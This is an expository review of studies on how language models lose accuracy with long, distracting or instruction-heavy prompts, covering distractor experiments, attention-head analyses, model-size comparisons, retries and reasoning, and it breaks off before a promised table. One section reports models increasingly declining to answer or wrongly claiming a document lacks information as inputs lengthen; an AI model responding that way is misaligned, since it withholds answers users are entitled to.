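Suppose the council officer pastes in 200 pages of council papers instead of the two-page bus report, and the model gives the wrong cause for the fall in passengers. It may have missed the paragraph about the timetable. It may have found that paragraph but relied on another, such as the one about the strike in the next town. Or the length of the prompt may have made it reason worse, whatever the extra pages were about.

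The explanation determines which pages the officer should remove. Cutting any page helps if the harm comes from length, but if it comes from misleading content, the officer has to find the few misleading pages and can keep the rest. The experiments on this question mostly measure whether an answer is right, so they are relevant to whether the model names the right cause, not to whether it keeps to the word limit.

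### Stray sentences and buried facts

In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and models solved fewer of them. One sentence adds so little text that length can hardly explain the loss. In *Lost in the Middle*, also from 2023, Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the needed fact to different positions in a long input. Models did best when it was near the start or the end and worst when it was in the middle, which suggests they had trouble finding it.

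Models have since become much better at finding a single fact. In a 2026 experiment, Eliav placed facts 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through documents of up to about 64,000 tokens. Each of the five models recalled at least 98% of the facts, so recall dropped at most slightly for those in the middle.

Unhelpful passages still make small models less accurate. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested a model with 1.9 billion parameters on questions from Google searches. The model answered 49% correctly when the prompt's only passage contained the answer. Adding one unhelpful passage between that passage and the question reduced this to 45%, and adding four reduced it to 38%. Accuracy was lowest when the passage with the answer was between unhelpful ones. Each passage had only about 200 words, so accuracy fell even in short prompts.

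### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate finding a fact from using it. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the prompt, its question at the end, and unrelated essays in between. In one run they asked the model to recite the evidence and question exactly, and in another to solve the problem. With the prompt extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without an error, about as many as it could without the essays, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

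The two runs show that the model had access to everything it needed. They don't completely rule out a failure to find the evidence, because a model that can recite it when asked may still overlook it while solving the problem.

The essays might also have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B both lost at least seven points on every task. Llama lost 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50. In one published answer, the model is given that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1. After 25,000 spaces, it writes that x2 is 100 and then, three steps later, that it doesn't have the value of x2. Scores still fell by up to 20 points when the spaces came before the whole problem, which kept the evidence and the question together.

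The commercial models of the time mostly lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points in maths, three in coding, one on the multiple-choice questions and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained six points in maths and lost fewer than four on each other task. The figures for Claude are hard to trust. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% that guessing among four options would give, so it must often have failed to pick an option. Its results on two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. The paper also gives two different version numbers for Claude.

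Blank spaces may also be a poor stand-in for harmless text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared several kinds of filler on the same multiple-choice test, using Qwen2.5 1.5B and prompts of 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from the model's attention | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

The spaces lowered the score by 23 points, while the neutral text lowered it by less than two. Training data rarely contains thousands of spaces in a row, so the whitespace test probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary length. However, this comparison covers only one small model at one length.

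The third row shows another test from Du and colleagues. They hid the filler from attention but left the numbering of positions unchanged, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were thousands of positions apart. Both open models still scored at least 7.9 points lower on every task with 30,000 hidden tokens. Length may not explain the whole drop, because Liu found that hiding text is itself harmful. In a fact-lookup test at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B's score fell 46 points when the filler was hidden but did not fall when the model could see it. Liu attributes this to the gap that hiding text leaves in the numbering, which is unlike anything in training.

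In the lookup test, the prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model must give the code. With neutral text around the statement, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored between 96% and 100% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When statements of the same form filled the space instead, it scored between 11% and 21%. Liu concludes that competition between statements, not length, causes the failures.

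The result for neutral text is convincing, at least for looking up one fact. The result for competing statements is less useful, because many of the prompts have no right answer. A 32,000-token prompt contains on average about 50 added statements that give the river a different code, and the model has no way to identify the true one in the setup Liu describes. Models scored between 97% and 100% when no other statement was about the river, but Liu had such prompts only up to 2,048 tokens. The council officer's problem is different, because a careful reader of the papers could tell that the strike happened in another town.

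### How few misleading passages do the damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used distractors that a careful reader could rule out. Each prompt contained one Wikipedia passage with the answer to a question. "Hard" distractors were passages that a keyword search had found for the same question, minus any that a checking model thought contained the answer. "Easy" distractors repeated a filler text that begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The researchers kept the length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 quiz questions, with prompts of 128,000 tokens:

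| Share of hard distractors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81.0% |
| 1% | 63.0% |
| 2% | 56.5% |
| 5% | 44.5% |
| 10% | 41.0% |
| 40% | 34.5% |
| 100% | 32.0% |

The first 5% of hard distractors caused three quarters of the total loss. A prompt of this length holds roughly a thousand passages, so about ten misleading ones were enough to lower the score by 18 points. This is one of the steepest declines in the data. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, lost only 12.5 points in total on the same questions, and about a third of that loss came from the first 10% of hard distractors.

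The proposed explanation uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the share of attention that goes to the passage with the answer is roughly

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*)

Here *a* is the attention that the distractors would draw, relative to the answer passage, if they were all easy, and *b* is the same ratio if they were all hard. (The formula leaves out a small term for the rest of the prompt.) Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that *b* is about 340 times *a*. In a long prompt, raising *p* from zero to 10% would then cut the answer's share of attention by a factor of up to 35. Raising *p* from 10% to 100% would cut the already small share by only another factor of ten.

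The formula fits the shape of the curve, but the one attempt to use it failed. When the researchers made attention more selective, which should have favoured the answer passage, accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They think this happened because the model had not been trained with more selective attention.

In the same data, added length sometimes lowered scores even when none of the passages were misleading. With easy filler, Qwen2.5 7B's score on the quiz questions fell from 89% at 4,000 tokens to 81% at 128,000. With random Wikipedia passages it fell from 88.5% to 42.5%, and more than half of that loss came between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Varied text on unrelated subjects is evidently much harder for this model than one repeated filler. The 80B model scored 98% on the quiz questions at both lengths with random passages. But on questions that require facts from more than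 one passage, its score fell from 85% to 69% with random passages, and did not fall with easy filler.

In a further experiment on two smaller models, researchers gradually shortened the prompt from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 by removing passages. In one version they removed only hard distractors. In the other they removed only random passages, so the amount of misleading text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens were left. Removing hard distractors helped more only after that, when almost none remained. Gao and colleagues conclude that partial filtering helps mainly because it shortens the prompt. For an officer using a model of this size, deleting half the misleading pages may be no better than deleting the same number of irrelevant ones.

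### Attention heads that weaken the right answer

An attention head is one of the attention operations a model runs in parallel, each with its own trained parameters. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help explain why an irrelevant sentence makes a correct answer less likely.

In one example, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowers the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. Contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat words from the prompt, can explain why "computers" becomes more likely, but not why the raw score of "Berlin" falls.

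The researchers gave each head a high score if it attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer than it did without that sentence. They call the top scorers intrusion heads. They then split each head's output by where the information came from. As expected, the extra support for words like "computers" came from the irrelevant sentence. But that sentence did almost nothing directly to reduce support for "Berlin", which fell because the heads took less information from the question. This makes sense if attention has a fixed total, since attending more to "computers" leaves less attention for "Germany".

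The content of the sentence may matter less than the example suggests. The difference in support for the right answer was much smaller when the researchers compared the sentence with filler text instead of an empty space, so part of the harm may come from having any text there at all.

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers chose about ten in each of four models, roughly 1% of the total, and stopped them from attending to the added context when the model computed its next token. That attention shifted to the rest of the prompt. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, but the change also worked on two sets of arithmetic problems, on questions that combine several passages and on medical questions. It recovered between 48.5% and 63.3% of the accuracy lost to the distractors, averaging 57%. The models kept most of the benefit of helpful context, because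 the researchers had left out heads that also retrieve useful facts. A set of twenty heads that included some of these fact-retrieving heads recovered only 30.5%.

A more drastic change recovered 97.6% on average. The researchers ran the model without the distractors, copied its internal state at the last position and pasted it into the run that included them. The high recovery is not very surprising, because the model computes its next token from that position. The method also requires a version of the prompt without the distractors, which could simply be used instead.

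The ten-head result is better evidence, since it changes the model's behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it. It applies to models of around seven billion parameters that had no training as assistants, and it leaves more than two fifths of the loss unexplained. (Applying it also requires access to the model's internals and knowing which part of the prompt is the added context.)

### Recall and refusals in long documents

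Eliav tested longer documents, using an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could have learned the facts in training. The documents ranged from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and came in four layouts. Some questions were about a single fact, such as the name of a system's star.

Recall stayed near its maximum up to 64,000 tokens and for some models up to 128,000, then declined. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled between 67% and 87% of the facts, depending on the layout, and Gemini 3.5 Flash between 93% and 100%. The other three models could not process documents that long.

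Length does not easily explain the largest drop. At the 128,000-token level, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts when the document was in plain text and between 82% and 87% in the other three layouts. The plain version was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens against 114,000 or more for the others. Perhaps the model had trouble separating one entry from the next. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so a few awkward questions could explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap of at least 44 points.

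Another type of question contained a false claim, such as a wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was right. The models almost never agreed with the claim. As the documents grew, however, they increasingly declined to answer:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
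| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | not tested |

Haiku recalled nearly all the facts at 64,000 tokens when asked directly, so an inability to find them can't alone explain its refusals at that length. Refusals also lowered the recall scores. In one layout at 512,000 tokens, three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers were statements that the document contained too little information.

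The models never invented a fact in 5,760 answers to questions about details the document left out. That is reassuring, but Eliav points out that a model that declines to answer nearly everything would also get a perfect score. The council officer would at least notice a refusal more easily than a wrong cause.

This experiment can't separate length from content either. A longer encyclopedia contains more entries of the same kind, with overlapping dates and names, so the number of similar facts grows with the number of tokens.

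### Frontier models on harder questions

Several tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that leading models now lose little accuracy on long inputs when they only have to look something up. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other commercial models scored close to the maximum on recall tasks with 512,000 tokens of input. The same models were often no better than simple guessing strategies at following balls under swapped cups or counting coins as they moved between piles.

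In those two games, a longer prompt is also a longer task, because every added line is another move to track. The *LEAPS* tasks that involve learning a pattern are more relevant to added context. In one, the model reads a chess player's past games and predicts the player's next move in a new position. More games should make this easier, and at moderate lengths they sometimes did, but performance declined when the inputs became very long. Some of the decline may come from the limit on how much reasoning the models could write, since reasoning models often reached it without making much progress.

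*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) kept the task the same and added only irrelevant text. The model had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two scientific papers. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. That fall isn't statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions at each length, the test could easily miss a real drop of ten points. The results also don't show what happens below 200,000 tokens. The kind of irrelevant text, from computer code to unconnected citation chains, made no clear difference.

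The length of the chain mattered much more. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 75% with eight papers in the chain to 54% with 32, mostly because it answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question about long chains. Tran and Saparov think models often stop searching before they reach the answer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar result for synthetic tasks with the length fixed at 128,000 tokens. Several leading models did well on the easier tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

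Length still has some effect on realistic questions, though it may be small. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analysed 6,550 questions and compared fairly short inputs with fairly long ones within each task. The longer inputs lowered the predicted score by one to two points, whether the question needed little reasoning or a lot. The loss was about 0.9 points greater when the evidence was scattered through the text than when it was close together.

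Added text may also do harm by shortening models' reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) measured how much text reasoning models wrote before answering. A few hundred distracting tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by half. On a sample of 30 competition maths problems, the resulting loss of accuracy was mainly on the medium and hard ones. This could help explain why a model can find one fact in hundreds of pages but fail when it has to combine several.

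## Whether size alone helps when the model family is held fixed

Suppose the council officer can choose between a small and a large version of the same model, and the large one costs several times as much per answer. The officer can't base the choice on gains from one model generation to the next, because new models also differ from old ones in training and how much computation they use per answer.

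Developers often release a family of models in several sizes that share a design and much of their training. Comparing models within one family removes many differences other than size, but not all. For example, a developer may train the small model partly on the large one's answers, or the large model may be a mixture-of-experts model while the small one is dense.

### Three ways to cope better

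A larger model can start at a higher success rate, lose fewer percentage points as instructions are added, or lose a smaller share of what it started with. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. These invented per-instruction rates show how the answers can differ:

| Model | 1 instruction | 10 instructions | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% |
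| Large A | 80% | 72% | 8 | 10% |
| Large B | 80% | 68% | 12 | 15% |
| Large C | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% |

Large A is better than the small model in all three ways. Large B loses more points than the small model but a smaller share of its score. Large C loses more points and a larger share, but it is still far ahead at ten instructions, so any of the large models is a better choice than the small one for an officer with ten instructions. The rate of decline matters for longer prompts, because Large C and the small model would have equal scores at 28 instructions if both kept falling in a straight line.

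One model's all-satisfied rate may fall more slowly than another's only because it follows each instruction more reliably to begin with. Suppose one model follows each instruction 90% of the time and another 80%, however many instructions there are. Going from two instructions to eight lowers the first model's all-satisfied rate from 81% to 43% and the second's from 64% to 17%. The second model loses more percentage points and a larger share of its starting rate, even though neither model got worse at following any single instruction.

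### Same family, more parameters

Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but it did barely better in Vasileva's test. The 405B model met 46.4% of instructions and the 70B model met 44.6%. They met every instruction in 12.4% and 11.6% of answers, respectively, and with about 4,000 prompts per model, that second difference could easily be chance. For both models, the share of answers that met every instruction fell below half when prompts contained two instructions.

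Vasileva concludes that scale doesn't predict how well models combine instructions, but bases this on ranking changes among models other than the Llama pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on single instructions and 11th on the overall per-instruction rate, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from sixth to third. Google doesn't publish either model's size, and missing answer tags lowered Pro's score. Pro also produced more fully compliant answers than Flash-Lite (39.4% against 24.1%). The Llama pair is better evidence for the conclusion, though it is only one pair, from 2024.

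In the same data, the rate of decline is a poor guide to overall ability. Both Llama models and GPT-5.5 kept more than 93% of their previous per-instruction success rate with each added instruction, but GPT-5.5 met about 80% of instructions overall and the Llama models about 45%.

Size made more difference when the task was to answer questions about a video. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Video-IFBench*, tested several families on prompts with up to 15 requirements, some about format and some about which part of the video to describe. A prompt might ask for only the cooking steps after the ingredients are mixed, in order and with timestamps. An answer passes if it covers the task and meets every requirement. These are the pass rates for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family:

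| Total parameters | Used per token | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 17.3% | not tested |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 19.6% | 32.2% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 22.6% | 37.2% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 30.4% | 46.1% |

The rates mostly rise with size, but without reasoning the 27B model did as well as the 122B model. This may be because the 27B model uses more parameters per token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 397B model also uses fewer per token than the 27B model, yet it did better. The 9B model with reasoning scored slightly higher than the 397B model without it, so adding reasoning helped the 9B model more than the increase in size did.

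Larger models may also pass more often because they understand the videos better. To pass, a model often has to find the right moment in the video or work out which of several conditions is true, and these were among the hardest parts of the test.

Liu and colleagues also report how two models from Google's Gemma 4 family performed on single-task prompts as the number of requirements grew. The small Gemma 4 E4B fell from 38.4% with one to four requirements to 7.1% with nine or more, while the 31B model fell from 53.7% to 29.2%. The larger model lost fewer points (24.5 against 31.3) and a smaller share of its initial score (46% against 82%).

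Much of that advantage could come from multiplying the success rates on individual requirements. Suppose the first group of prompts averaged 2.5 requirements and the last group ten, and each model's success rate on each requirement stayed the same. The larger model's lead would then grow from 1.4 to 1 to 3.8 to 1, close to the measured 4.1 to 1. This calculation is rough, but it gives little reason to think that added requirements disturb the 31B model less, since that model may just be better at meeting each one.

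### Keeping the task right

Qi and colleagues measured something different, the share of solved problems that a model still solves after they add requirements its own answer had already met. This is a measure of relative loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average share kept rises steadily with size:

| Size | Solved at first | Share kept, average | Maths | Combining facts | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
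| 1.5B | 27.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| 7B | 50.5% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| 14B | 56.1% | 67.9% | 90.3% | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| 32B | 57.5% | 75.0% | 92.8% | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| 72B | 59.9% | 78.4% | 90.9% | 80.1% | 64.2% |

The average rises steadily, but the pattern differs across the three kinds of task. In maths, nearly all the gain comes between 1.5B and 7B. On questions that combine several facts, the share kept dips at 7B and then rises. In coding, it falls by almost 20 points between 1.5B and 14B before recovering, and at 72B it is barely higher than for the smallest model. Llama 3.1's average rises less, from 70.8% at 8B to 77.7% at 70B.

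The largest Qwen model lost more percentage points than the smallest. The 1.5B model solved 27.4% of problems at first and lost about ten points, while the 72B model solved 59.9% and lost about 13. Large B in the invented table shows the same pattern. The 14B model lost the most, about 18 points.

The comparison is also less direct because each model was tested only on the problems it had already solved. The 72B model's set probably included harder problems, where a change to the prompt could more easily cause a failure. If so, the test understates the benefit of size. On the other hand, the smallest model may have solved a larger share of its problems by luck and would fail some of those on any second attempt, which could make the benefit of size look larger than it is.

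Later training mattered about as much as size. DeepSeek trained the 14B Qwen2.5 base model on long worked solutions, and the resulting model kept 79.1% of its successes on average, slightly more than Qwen's own 72B model. Its advantage over Qwen's 14B version came entirely from coding, where it kept 81.7% and Qwen's version kept 42.8%. It kept slightly less than Qwen's version on the other two kinds of task. The same kind of training did not change the average for Llama 3.1 8B.

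### Staying in character for 100 rounds

A persona is an instruction that applies to every answer in a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, cut each off at ten points, and asked the same test questions at each point to see how the answers changed as the history grew.

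The models gradually slipped out of character, and did so faster when the user asked for recipes or travel plans than when the user interviewed the character. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how model size affected the change between the start and end of a conversation. A positive figure means that larger models declined less or improved more.

| Measure | Effect of one step up in size | 95% confidence interval |
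|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | +13.8 | 5.4 to 22.2 |
| Questions about the character | +17.9 | 12.9 to 23.0 |
| General instructions | −4.2 | −7.7 to −0.7 |
| IFBench | +1.0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |

Size clearly helped models keep the persona. The result for IFBench, the only one of the four that uses programmatic checks, is consistent with size having no effect. But IFBench accuracy changed little over most conversations, so larger models had little decline to avoid.

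The figure for general instructions is negative because answers improved less in larger models as the persona faded, not because they got worse. The persona had perhaps hurt larger models less to begin with. A separate regression supports this, with each step up in size narrowing the gap between answers with and without a persona by 8.9 points on general instructions and 1.5 on IFBench. The 8.9 is hard to trust, however, because another model judged those answers, and it agreed with a human annotator on only 58% of a sample of 50.

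The "steps" are also a crude measure of size. The first step contains the smaller model from each of three families, the second contains the larger one, and the third contains only Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google doesn't publish. Part of the estimated effect of size may therefore be a difference between Gemini and the other models. Models within a family also differ in more than size. The larger Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion per token, fewer than the 4B model it is compared with, and the two Nemotron models derive from different versions of Llama. Even the largest models still had significant losses.

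### Ignoring values that are out of date

The bus report might give a passenger figure for every month, but the officer wants only the latest. Wang and Sun (2025) tested a harder version of this in *Unable to Forget*. Their prompt contained entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: seascape". There were 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 entries in the main experiment, and the model had to give the last entry for every category. Models often gave an earlier entry instead.

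Accuracy at picking the current figure fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of entries, so going from 10 to 20 entries lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Wang and Sun scored each model by the area under this curve and divided the models into four size classes. In a regression on 30 models, size class predicted the score (p = 0.005), but the maximum prompt length a model accepts did not (p = 0.89).

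The two factors together explained only 26% of the variation between models. Among models with similar maximum prompt lengths, the link with size was stronger. Wang and Sun report a squared correlation of 0.673, but the accompanying p-value fits an unsquared correlation of 0.673, in which case size class would account for about 45% of the variation in rank.

The area under the curve combines a model's starting accuracy with its rate of decline, but the curves show the two separately. Medium and large models both started with perfect accuracy, but by 400 entries per category, all but one of the medium models had dropped to zero, while the large ones still did fairly well. The large models therefore declined more slowly. Some of this gap could reflect differences between developers, but the researchers found the same tendency within families when they presented the entries in a fixed order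 instead of mixing them. With a fixed order, each model stayed close to perfect up to some number of entries and then failed abruptly, and this number was higher for larger models in a family.

Mixture-of-experts models did no better than dense models of similar total size, and often did worse. Wang and Sun suspect that performance depends on the number of parameters used per token rather than the total, which would also fit some of the Qwen3.5 results.

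Accuracy also declined when the stream stayed the same and the models had to report more items from it. In this experiment, they were asked for the latest entry in anywhere from one to all 46 categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but less than 5% of the time when asked about 46. Larger models again declined more gradually. The task resembles a prompt with many instructions because the model has to produce more correct items in one answer, though here it must also pick each item out from hundreds of outdated ones.

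These results contrast with the finding that larger models more readily obey stray remarks in a document. Larger models were better at resisting both old entries and false statements, which are wrong answers to the question.

### Instructions for one section and for the whole document

*LIFT*, published by AI21 Labs in October 2026, is the broadest recent comparison, covering 17 models and 784 prompts. Each prompt asks for a document on a topic from Wikipedia. Most prompts include an outline and attach instructions to particular sections. For example, in a document about the ice hockey world championships, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other prompts have no outline, and their instructions apply to the whole document.

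The score is a weighted share of the instructions met, with 10% of the weight on following the outline if the prompt has one. For prompts with an outline, the last column below gives the change in a section's score each time the researchers added instructions elsewhere in the document.

| Model | Section instructions | Whole-document instructions | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | −1.5% |
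| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.60 | 0.58 | −2.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | −5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 | −3.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.4% |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 0.86 | 0.73 | −1.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.69 | 0.60 | −4.7% |

The researchers estimated the last column by using the same outlines at four levels of load, from few instructions to many. They grouped sections by how many instructions each had of its own, fitted a straight line to the scores within each group, and averaged the slopes.

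The small models started lower and declined faster. Over the three steps, GPT-5 nano lost about 16% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1%. The individual slopes are uncertain, since the researchers give no margins of error and Claude Fable 5 lost 3.5% per step in short documents but nothing in long ones. Most of these comparisons are also between models of different generations, so they don't isolate the effect of size. The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which is presumably smaller. Sol started higher and declined less. Between the lightest and heaviest loads in short documents, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.92, while Luna's fell from 0.88 to 0.71.

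The true differences may be larger, because a model judged whether answers followed the instructions about content, tables, lists and code. In a check against human labels, this judge accepted 97% of the good answers but also 58% of the bad ones. At those rates, a real ten-point difference between two models on these instructions would be measured as only about four points.

The ranking is very different when instructions cover the whole document. GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 at 0.71 and scored above Claude Fable 5. However, these prompts had at most ten instructions, while the others could have dozens. An appendix to *LIFT* tests whether the number of instructions explains why the leading models' scores fell. Among prompts with ten or fewer instructions, every model except Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse when the instructions covered the whole document.

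This rules out the total number of instructions as the explanation, but the number that apply to the same text could still explain it. Eight instructions spread over four sections leave two for each, whereas eight whole-document instructions all apply at once. Whole-document instructions may also clash, because AI21's software doesn't check each prompt for conflicts. A rule to write everything in capitals could break a code example that another instruction requires. The same two instructions would cause no trouble if they applied to separate sections.

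GPT-5 nano's result is therefore weak evidence that small models are as good as large ones at whole-document instructions. Its average for section instructions was lower, probably because those prompts asked for much more. Other small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, did poorly on whole-document instructions, and the very large Kimi K3 scored best. But larger models don't always do much better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly higher than Qwen3 32B, and extra training on similar tasks raised Qwen3 32B to 0.90, above all of them.

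## Whether reasoning, retries, rewriting or training removes the failures

The council officer can't change a model's size, but can ask it to plan its answer, request several drafts or reword the prompt. A developer can also train the model further. Each remedy is a partial test of what causes the failures, because the three views predict different results:

| Remedy | If the prompt exceeds the model's capacity | If small errors multiply | If other text misleads the model |
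|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or longer reasoning | Helps if the model can take a few instructions at a time | Helps if the model checks its draft | Could help or harm |
| Several tries | Gains little, because the load stays the same | Gains a lot | Gains little, because the misleading text stays |
| Rewriting the prompt | Helps if the list becomes shorter or clearer | Helps if each instruction becomes easier to follow | Helps if the misleading text goes |
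| Training | Raises the capacity | Raises the per-instruction rate | Can teach the model to ignore the text |

### Planning, checking and room to finish

Vasileva tested three models with and without a request to write a plan before answering, under the same output limit. Planning made no difference overall. With eight instructions, the fitted curves give a per-instruction rate of about 64% in both conditions. The models mostly followed the request to plan: two wrote the plan every time and the third did so 56% of the time.

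Raising the output limit helped more, even without a plan. Under the original limit, most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers broke at least one instruction once a prompt had three instructions. Under the higher limit, this happened once a prompt had five. Each added instruction lowered the model's per-instruction success rate by 27% under the original limit and by 12% under the higher one. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it had probably been running out of output space on many prompts.

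Vasileva also gave models their own answers to check and revise. The all-satisfied rate did not change for Claude Opus 4.7, but it rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have gained most because some of its errors, such as leaving out the answer tags, were easy to fix. The comparison is rough because a few second passes produced no answer.

A model can only correct an error it detects, and the models in Kruthof's study marked almost every broken requirement as met. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) cites a finding that agents make more errors on a second attempt when the failed first attempt stays in the prompt, so starting again could work better than revising.

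### Why five tries gain less than expected

In Vasileva's test of retries, three models answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success if any of the five answers met every instruction. If a single try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. The table compares the largest gain Vasileva measured for each model with the gain this formula predicts.

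| Model | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51 | 24 |

The models gained only about two-fifths as much from retrying as they would have if the tries had been independent. Nearly all of the five answers to each prompt were different, so the models weren't repeating themselves word for word. Vasileva concludes that a model tends to fail the same prompts each time.

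Suppose, for illustration, that a model fully complies with 30 of 90 prompts on a single try. If it has the same one-in-three chance on every prompt, five tries at each should produce a compliant answer to about 78 prompts, a gain of 48. If it instead always fails on 40 prompts and has a 60% chance on each of the other 50, a single try still succeeds on 30 prompts on average, but five tries succeed on only about 50. The gain is then 20, about two-fifths of the gain in the first case.

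This can happen even if failures are nearly independent within an answer. A model that can't count its own words will fail a word-count instruction on all five tries, whether or not it follows the other instructions. Multiplying the success rates still predicts how often an answer will be perfect, but the errors may not be random slips that another try would avoid.

Retries and self-correction each allowed models to take one or two more instructions before most of their answers failed. The retry result also assumes that someone can pick out the compliant answer. That is easy with a program that checks every instruction, but much harder for someone who has five drafts and no such program. (GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the main test, does not accept the setting that varies its answers, so Vasileva could not include it in the retries.)

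Some evidence also suggests that reasoning reduces the effect of load. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) included prompts in which two or more instructions conflicted. As the prompts grew from two instructions to 12, Qwen3.5 models became about 18 points less likely to follow any of the conflicting options. Most of that drop occurred with reasoning turned off. But the drop was specific to one prompt layout, and neither Qwen3 nor OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed a clear change.

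### Reasoning when other text points the wrong way

A model that reasons more also spends more time on whatever else is in the prompt. *Lost in the Noise* took questions from 11 existing tests and added either an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation, or a passage that a model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The model-written passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0.

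The researchers then sorted the prompts into five groups by how similar the added text was to the question. As similarity rose, the models wrote longer reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. The paper describes this as inverse scaling, in which more computation makes the answers worse.

The experiment doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the errors, because the researchers never varied the amount of reasoning on the same prompt, and a confusing passage could both lengthen the reasoning and cause the error. They found that longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the models probably spent the extra reasoning on text that looked relevant. The result shows that models don't reliably overcome the confusion by reasoning, but it doesn't show that cutting the reasoning short would help. DistractionIF doesn't settle the question either, since reasoning helped some Qwen3 models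 ignore stray remarks and made others worse at it.

Giving models tools such as a document search and a calculator raised their scores on prompts without distractors but lowered their scores on prompts with them.

Reasoning helped much more in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026), where the instruction conflicts with a pattern in the conversation. In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between one and 50 turns in which the model appears to have answered "EU", and ask one more question. In other versions, the model must write a full answer, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. The table gives the share of final answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

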